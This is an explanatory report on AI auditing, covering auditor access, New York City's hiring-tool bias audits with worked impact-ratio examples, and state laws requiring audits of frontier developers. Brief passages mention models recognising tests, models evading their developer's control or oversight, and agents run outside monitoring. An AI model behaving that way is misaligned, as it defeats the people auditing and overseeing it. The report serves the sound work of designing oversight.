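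| Scores, settings and logs | Repeat runs exactly, change one component, study real use | "Customers used the tested version in June" | Which weaknesses a search inside the model would reveal |
| Model weights | Calculate which inputs affect a score, search for harmful inputs, retrain a copy | "A ten-day search found no hidden text that raises scores" | Which training records caused a fault |
| Training data | Trace faults to their source, look for copies of test records | "None of the test CVs was in the training data" | Why the company chose those data |
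| Staff and internal records | Interview people, compare messages with official documents | "The company knew about the fault before release" | Anything that nobody wrote down or will admit |

In 2024, outside auditors of the most capable models usually worked without access to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to calculate its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that auditors who can only submit queries will miss rare failures and can't explain the ones they find. It called for auditors to have "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to information such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

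Access to the ranker's weights and training data can help an auditor find rare faults. Suppose the ranker unfairly lowers the scores of applicants from one small town, who send one CV in every 5,000. If the auditor submits 2,000 random CVs, there is a 67% chance that none comes from the town. With the weights, the auditor could calculate how strongly each part of a CV affects its score, and might notice that addresses matter more than they should. With the training data, the auditor might find that the only past applicants from the town applied to an employer that rejected everyone.

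The argument for deeper access has become stronger since 2024, because models now often recognise tests. But it isn't always necessary. Queries are enough to show that a ranker treats women's names worse than men's, and a regulator could act on that without knowing the cause. Weights are also of limited use to an auditor who can't interpret them. Researchers still can't read a large model's intentions from its weights, so an auditor who found nothing suspicious there couldn't conclude that the model was safe. For the ranker, the logs and a few honest interviews would probably be more useful than the weights.

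Developers object that wider access could expose trade secrets and personal data, and that every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues answered that auditors could work on the developer's premises, use restricted software connections and be legally bound to confidentiality. The EU has been cautious, allowing even a notified body to examine a model directly only as a last resort.

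The auditor may also need secrecy, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them. *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that good outside evaluation requires protecting both sides' privacy. One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the test, and both agree on the program that runs the test on the model. Only the agreed results leave the enclave.

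An enclave works best when the auditor already knows what to measure. A good investigation often changes direction after an unexpected result, and each change would need a new program and the developer's agreement. An enclave also doesn't prove that the model inside is the one customers use, so the auditor would have to compare the model's digital fingerprint with that of the released version.

### How governments are forming a profession

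California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to begin selecting and regulating independent verification organisations. The agency must also convene working groups on standards and procedures. Each organisation will report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The public may therefore learn little about how well the system works before 2029.

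AB 1405, the law behind the register of auditors, is more specific about their conduct. Under the summary on CalMatters, registered auditors:

- must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law;
- may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit;
- may not audit a company if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence;
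- may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Earlier drafts would have banned auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law mentions only a ban during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a generous report and apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, unless the general rule on relationships prevents it.

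Licensed accountants can avoid some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. This saves accountants from duplicate regulation, but an accounting licence is little evidence that its holder can judge a ranking model.

The register's importance will depend on what counts as a "covered" audit. A 2025 draft analysed by the California Assembly defined the term as an independent AI system audit that a state statute requires. If the final definition is similar, the register will affect few people until California requires more audits.

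Virginia's legislature has started by passing HB 797, which asks the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study independent verification organisations. Transparency Coalition says the commission is to recommend legislation to license them, and expects a bill in early 2027. Brown, discussing the Senate version, describes a study of whether a framework is feasible, so the commission could also advise against one. The commission has to consider whether risks can be measured, which standards exist and what other states do. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

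The United Kingdom is trying to build an AI auditing profession before deciding whether to regulate it. In September 2025 its technology department published the *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, with £11 million for an innovation fund. A consortium of interested groups is to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework. Because the scheme is voluntary, it can change quickly if the first version is poor, but bad auditors can ignore it. ISO/IEC 42006 already sets narrower rules for bodies that certify AI management systems.

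### Capacity, cost and capture

The shortage of qualified auditors is a better argument for delaying compulsory audits than for leaving everything to the developers. Critics of compulsory audits can point to the platform audits, where even the largest accountancy firms struggled with the technical part. If thousands of companies suddenly needed an auditor, many would hire whoever was available, and the reports would create unwarranted confidence. Supporters can answer that few people will train for a profession without customers. Legislators can phase in the duty, starting with the systems that could do the most harm, and auditors can combine specialists in one team.

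Audits cost small companies a larger share of their sales. If a thorough audit of the ranker costs €60,000, that is 3% of annual sales for a company that sells €2 million a year and 0.003% for one that sells €2 billion. Customers could share the cost of a single audit, and a small provider could limit the expensive work to the parts that affect decisions about people. But an auditor who charges €5,000 for the whole job probably can't do much more than read the documents.

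Capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they should be checking, is harder to prevent. Auditors who want repeat business may avoid difficult findings. Large firms may also shape the rules through working groups, because small charities and rejected applicants can't spare the time to attend. Brown quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which wants a profession that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". Licensing could make capture worse if only large firms can afford to qualify.

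The Gujarat experiment suggests a remedy in which companies pay into a common fund and a public agency assigns auditors and repeats some of their work. This would be harder for AI than for pollution, because random assignment might send a specialist in medical images to a company that ranks CVs, and repeating an audit costs far more than repeating a measurement. The agency could instead choose at random among auditors with the right expertise and recheck only a few central findings. California will charge fees for its register, but the money will pay for running it. Nothing in the summaries of the two laws stops a company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

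## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain hiring software. Employers choose and pay their own auditors. The law is one of the few of its kind that researchers and a public auditor have studied in practice. They found very few published audits and a weak system for catching violations, but they couldn't establish how many employers were breaking the law.

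### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, lists three conditions a tool must meet to be covered in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It must help an employer make employment decisions, which include screening. It must also substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making. The law doesn't cover software that searches a CV database for people who haven't applied.

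The third condition is the hardest to apply. A tool meets it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

If an employer interviews the 20 applicants whom the invented CV ranker puts first, the law covers this use. A second employer weights the ranker's score and a recruiter's rating equally. The score doesn't outweigh the rating, so on a literal reading this employer needs no audit, even though the score decides every case in which the recruiter's ratings are close. In the EU, the ranker would be high-risk at both companies. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment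 on the draft rules, objected that the rules defined the covered tools too narrowly.

### What employers must do

An employer must comply if the job is based at an office in the city, even part-time, or is remote but attached to such an office. Employment agencies located in the city must comply too. Before using a covered tool, the employer must:

- make sure that an independent auditor has audited it within the past year;
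- publish a summary with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios, along with the date the employer began using the tool;
- give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice, and say which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

The invented company could arrange an audit for all its customers, but each employer would remain responsible for making sure it was done. DCWP doesn't approve auditors, but it excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a significant financial interest in either.

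An applicant who simply distrusts the ranking tool probably can't insist on avoiding it, because DCWP's guidance requires only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws. DLA Piper, however, says applicants can "opt out" by requesting another selection process.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without an audit is a separate violation, so an employer that used the ranker daily for a year without one could owe as much as $546,500. But if the employer estimated its chance of being caught at 2%, the expected fine would be at most about $11,000, which may be less than the cost of an audit.

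### Calculating an impact ratio

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose an employer in New York uses the ranker on 1,800 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 192 | 24% | 24 / 30 = 0.80 |

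The auditor repeats the calculation for the race and ethnicity categories that larger employers report to the federal government, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The combinations matter because a tool can treat men and women equally overall, and Black and white applicants equally overall, while disadvantaging two of the four groups:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
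| **White applicants** | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| **Black applicants** | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Here the tool selects 30% of men, 30% of women, 30% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are all 1.00. But white women and Black men each have a ratio of 0.50.

For tools that only give each applicant a score, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This rate can hide a difference among the highest scorers, from whom employers choose. If 520 of 1,000 men and 380 of 800 women scored above the median, the rates would be 52% and 47.5%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.91. But if the employer interviewed only the 180 highest scorers, and 130 of them were men, the ratio for interviews would be 0.48.

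An impact ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose 400 more women apply without a licence that the job requires, and the ranker correctly selects none of them. The women's selection rate falls from 24% to 16% and the ratio from 0.80 to 0.53, although the ranker hasn't changed. A poor ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. A good ratio doesn't prove fairness either, because the ranker could select equal shares of men and women and still miss far more of the suitable women than of the suitable men. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it wouldn't answer the open question about the ranker's accuracy for applicants over 55.

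### The four-fifths rule of thumb

Many readers of these audits look for a ratio of at least 0.80. This threshold comes from 1978 federal guidelines, under which enforcement agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the notice adopting its rules, DCWP (2023) described the city's calculations as consistent with the same section of those guidelines, but the city did not adopt the four-fifths threshold.

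The four-fifths threshold has never been a reliable test for bias. The women in the first table have a ratio of exactly 0.80, so they don't fall below it. Yet if the ranker selected men and women at the same rate, a gap of six percentage points would arise by chance in only about one in 220 samples of 1,800 applicants.

In a small group, the rule can flag a difference that is due to chance. If the ranker selects 4 of 20 applicants from one ethnic group, their selection rate is 20% and their ratio to the group with a 30% rate is 0.67. One more selection would raise the ratio to 0.83. With so few applicants, the 95% interval for the group's true rate runs from about 8% to 42%. An auditor should therefore report the numbers behind each ratio and its uncertainty, although DCWP has set no requirement for statistical significance.

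### Very small groups and pooled data

The auditor may leave a category out of the impact-ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. A group of 20 among 1,800 applicants is 1.1%, so the auditor could exclude it. This avoids reporting ratios that one decision could change substantially, but the limit should be a number of people, not a percentage. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure well. In an audit of 300, the auditor would have to include a group of six, because it is exactly 2%.

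Employers can also pool their data. An employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' records if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling produces larger groups, but a big employer's results can hide a small one's:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
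| Large employer | 600 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 0.33 |
| Both together | 660 of 2,200 | 620 of 2,200 | 0.94 |

The small employer could lawfully publish the 0.94. An applicant who wanted the employer's own figures would have to ask for them, and the employer wouldn't have to provide them.

If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP sets no requirements for those data, except that the summary must explain their source and why the auditor used them. DCWP forbids guessing applicants' sex or ethnicity, so the auditor has to count people who didn't state them as "unknown". If most applicants don't answer, the ratios describe only the minority who did.

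*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits made under the law while building compliance software for their firm, Eticas.ai. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), also lists data reliability and the metrics among the problems they met.

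### Why there is no pass mark

An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the ranker without breaking Local Law 144. DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action after an audit. Other federal, state and city laws determine whether the employer has discriminated, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

There are reasons not to set a fixed threshold. Some tools would fail it because of who applied, and it would encourage employers to adjust their selections until the ratio reached 0.80. Publication might work without a threshold if applicants avoided employers with poor results, or if vendors competed to have good ones.

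Requiring employers to publish audit results without setting a pass mark gives them a reason not to publish. An impact ratio of 0.40 on a careers page could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, while an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it publishes nothing. If employers with poor results are more likely to withhold them, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

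### What students found on employers' websites

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In the first months of enforcement, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices to applicants. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.80.

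The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. An employer that posted no audit might not use a hiring tool, might use one in a way that the rules don't cover, or might be breaking the law, and a visitor to its website can't tell which. The share of employers that complied with the duty to publish would be 4.6% if all 391 used covered tools, but 46% if only 39 did. The study is good evidence that applicants rarely saw an audit, but it can't be used to calculate the rate of violations.

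Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may also explain the good ratios. That fits the incentive to stay silent, but it's possible that most audited tools did select groups at similar rates.

### What people inside the system described

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. It did not define clearly enough which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, vendors and employers largely worked out its meaning among themselves. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

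Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems were, but they help explain how an audit can satisfy the rules and still give an applicant very little information. An auditor who receives only a spreadsheet of selections can calculate every ratio correctly without knowing whether the employer left out some vacancies.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. The auditors interviewed officials, read procedures and checked how the city handled complaints.

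They also called 311, the city's general helpline, with test complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which offers help with these bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

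The Comptroller's auditors then repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published bias audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The figure counts issues rather than companies, and nobody has established that each was a violation. Still, such a large gap suggests that DCWP's reviewers missed problems. They hadn't used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although DCWP had acknowledged its limited technical expertise.

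DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had already published an audit. Reviewing those companies could reveal bad audits, but not employers that had failed to publish one.

### What the city has changed since

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, training, more help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It will also use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the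 Comptroller had found.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an energetic commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, as well as pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that his plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate, and the new division could look for employers that have published nothing, a search DCWP had refused to make a year earlier.

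The City Council has mostly ordered more study. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a report on how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It does not change private employers' duties.

### Why so few audits are visible

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers decide that the law doesn't apply to them | The "substantially assists" test depends on facts that only the employer knows | How many employers have made this decision, and how many were right | Records from a random sample of employers of how they weigh scores |
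| Enforcement depends on complaints | Misrouted calls, very few complaints, few reviews | Why so few employers published before anyone knew how weak enforcement would be | Unannounced inspections, followed by a count of new audits |
| Few employers use covered tools | It fits an empty careers page equally well | The interviewees' account of parties shaping the definition in practice | A survey of employers' software, checked against vendors' customer lists |

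The failures at 311 alone can't explain the lack of complaints. If three in four calls were misrouted, perfect routing would have produced about four times as many telephone complaints, which would still be few. A more basic obstacle is that DCWP asks people for the name and type of the tool. An applicant whose employer broke the law by giving no notice would seldom know either, or even that software had ranked her.

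Employers' discretion is probably the most important of the three explanations. It can explain both the lack of posted audits in the first months and the good ratios in the audits that were published. Weak enforcement meant nobody challenged employers' decisions. Low use is harder to rule out because no reliable count of covered tools exists. It also overlaps with discretion, since an employer that reduces the ranker's weight from 60% to 50% has stopped using a covered tool without changing its software.

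### What other legislators can learn

Two states that have since regulated hiring software chose not to require bias audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Illinois has banned AI with discriminatory effects in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell employees when they use AI. The state has postponed its detailed rules on notice. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows parts of New York's framework but relies on notices to applicants and employees. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to publish the results.

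A notice law can have the same weakness as New York's law if the duty to give notice depends on how much the software influenced a decision. In Connecticut, the duty applies only if the output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, and the employer will usually be the first to judge that. California's register of auditors wouldn't help, because it doesn't list the companies that need audits.

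A better remedy would be for a city to require every employer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with a short reason. The students could then have separated employers that claimed an exemption from those that ignored the law, and inspectors could have checked a random sample of the claims. The EU has a similar rule for providers, who must register a system even when they consider it exempt from the high-risk rules.

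New York's experience is weaker evidence about whether bias audits reduce discrimination. The students, the interviewers and the Comptroller didn't measure who got jobs. The audits are also narrow, so even if they changed little, a thorough examination of the ranker, with access to its data and logs, might still work. To measure the effect, researchers would need hiring records from before and after July 2023, from employers inside and outside the city. Comparing employers that publish audits with those that don't would mislead them, because an employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to fear from publishing than one with 0.60.

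## Audits of the developers of the most capable models

Each of New York City's bias audits covers one tool used for one purpose. The language model inside the invented CV ranker may also write software, answer medical questions and work as an agent on thousands of computers, so its developer can't test every use before release. Audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, therefore examine how these companies manage risks as well as how their models behave.

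### Why auditors examine the company

An accurate test of a model can still give the wrong impression of the risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks. Someone who steals the model's weights could retrain it to help, so the result is weak evidence of low risk if the developer protects the weights poorly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". It recommends that auditors examine a company's software, computing hardware and governance together.

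Some risks arise before a model's release, because developers first use new models on their own systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that recent incidents involved models that the companies hadn't released. An audit that began at release would miss these incidents and reveal little about who in the company can stop a training run.

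Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. American state laws are narrower. The Illinois law covers "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An Illinois audit of the ranker's supplier would therefore not cover whether its model treats women's CVs fairly.

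### What the EU and three states require

| Rules | Companies covered | Main duties | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Follow a safety framework, evaluate models, report to the AI Office | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | The company describes how it uses them |
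| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

The EU code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for these models. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators reduces the amount of outside testing. The evaluators also don't check whether the company keeps its other promises.

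SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach" because it requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standards for the explanation. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model.

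*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends laws that let companies design their own safeguards, since companies have most of the expertise, and give government bodies the power to check their claims. The companies' disclosures also give legislators evidence for later rules. But a promise as vague as "appropriate testing" is very hard to break, and a published framework doesn't show whether anyone follows it.

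Illinois added the audit to address the second problem. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance apart from this requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes on the bill of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The duty to have a safety framework starts on the same day. An auditor who began work in January 2028 would have hardly any record of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine, though most developers will already have frameworks for California.

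The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on the framework, the reports on new models, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and misleading statements about risk. Other sections cover incident reports and whistleblower protection, so a clean audit wouldn't show that the company had reported its incidents.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, protection of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. An auditor can object if a subject is missing or the company ignored its own procedure. But the Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it.

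The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The text doesn't expressly mention interviews or access to the model. The company may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they make it harder to keep a record of evidence, which is expected under the generally accepted auditing standards that the Act requires audits to follow. Without copies, an auditor may be unable to defend its conclusion a year later.

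Besides banning financial interests between the two sides, the Act forbids the company to make payment depend on the result. The company still chooses the auditor, however, and nothing in the Act expressly stops the auditor from selling it other services. The lead auditor signs a report that must include:

- whether the company has substantially complied, with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
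- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible and what power they have;
- the people involved in the audit and their conflicts of interest;
- the method used and the kinds of information reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company, not the auditor, makes the redactions. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. It may keep the permitted redactions even if the state asks for the report. A separate clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials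 to obtain some.

A company that doesn't have an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Only the attorney general can sue. A critical audit report doesn't lead to a fine by itself, but the attorney general could use it as evidence, which gives companies a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

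### Whether the threshold catches current models

When Illinois passed the law, McDonald Hopkins expected it to affect companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*Big tech, meet big oversight*, 2026). The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that.

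The statute's definition counts both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. If Anthropic's figures had left out this later training, adding it could have brought the company's models back above the threshold. But backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion, reports that Anthropic has confirmed that its figures include the later training.

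The definition matters most for models that a developer keeps training. Here are three invented cases:

| Model | Operations | Frontier model under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of 6 × 10²⁵, then reinforcement learning of 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The same model after another 2 × 10²⁵ of training | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| A small model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations on the answers of a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵, unless the larger model's training counts too | Probably not |

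The third case involves distillation, which *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) describes as a way to get powerful capabilities with a fraction of the computing power. The Act doesn't mention distillation. It also doesn't say whether to count the computing power used for failed experiments or for generating training data with another model.

Anthropic is probably still subject to the Act. The word "most" suggests that some of its models took more than 10²⁶ operations, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Forum members guess that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed that threshold, but Anthropic hasn't published figures for each model. The framework has to apply only to the company's frontier models, so an auditor could examine how Anthropic handles its largest model without having to look at a smaller one that millions of people use.

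The threshold is also hard to enforce because most developers keep their computing figures secret. A company that decides it is below the threshold does not have to hire an auditor, so its calculation goes unaudited.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. He also thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

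David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic's figures, published four days after he spoke, suggest at least one leading company needs far fewer. The burden on small companies is a fair concern, but a revenue condition can address it. Illinois already limits the audit to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so lowering the computing threshold would not force a start-up to hire an auditor.

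A lower threshold would also go out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years from now. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested pacing AI development by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replies that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, through which models learn many of their useful skills. A threshold based on a company's research spending may stay useful for longer, since spending tends to rise while the computing needed for a given capability falls.

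### Assurance levels and expiry dates

An Illinois report must describe the auditor's method, but the Act doesn't define levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly judge a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, proposed as a starting point for all frontier AI |
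| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, interview staff and assess risks across the company over several months | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Unlike limited and reasonable assurance in accounting, the levels depend partly on how much the auditor has to trust the company. For example, a developer could show an auditor a complete log of its agents' actions on one group of computers while secretly running other agents on a second group. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the log. An AAL-4 auditor would need some way to account for all the company's computing, and nobody yet knows how to do this securely at a reasonable cost.

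Like Gomez and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits for slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and constant automated checks. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. If an auditor concluded in March that a company monitored all its internal agents, and the company moved half of them to an unmonitored system in May, the conclusion would expire then. Under the Illinois schedule, the public might not learn of the change until the following year's report.

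### Testing whether people understand the work

Most audits examine documents, systems and controls, but Bodkin and colleagues want to examine what developers' staff know, because AI now does so much of their research. They cite company reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By August 2026, Claude was completing most of the work from a general instruction in 26% of Anthropic's research and development. A person still approves the results, but can do so without understanding them.

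In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses and studies an important piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting, without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process behind it, and have a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can.

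If the team fails, it stops work on that piece and any release that depends on it until it corrects the problem, though it can appeal. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. This is stricter than an ordinary audit finding, which a manager can promise to address later.

As with checks of releases, a small random sample can reveal a widespread problem but easily misses a rare one. If a team doesn't understand 10% of its work, audits of 20 randomly chosen pieces have an 88% chance of including at least one that it doesn't understand. If it doesn't understand 1%, the chance is only 18%, so auditors would do better to choose the work that could cause the most harm.

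Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. This fits their concern that people understand the code less well, but open-source projects may differ from the companies developing the most capable models, and fewer comments don't prove less understanding. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI's help understood it less well than those who learned without AI.

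A team could study for the meeting and forget everything a week later, although even that would be more than some researchers now do. A team can also understand its system well when the system is dangerous. The method seems most useful as an addition to tests of the model. It also checks whether staff understand what they approve, which the ISO/IEC 42001 standard doesn't test. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under that standard that include model development.

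### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026 the evaluator METR published a review of one claim in Anthropic's risk report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because it thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

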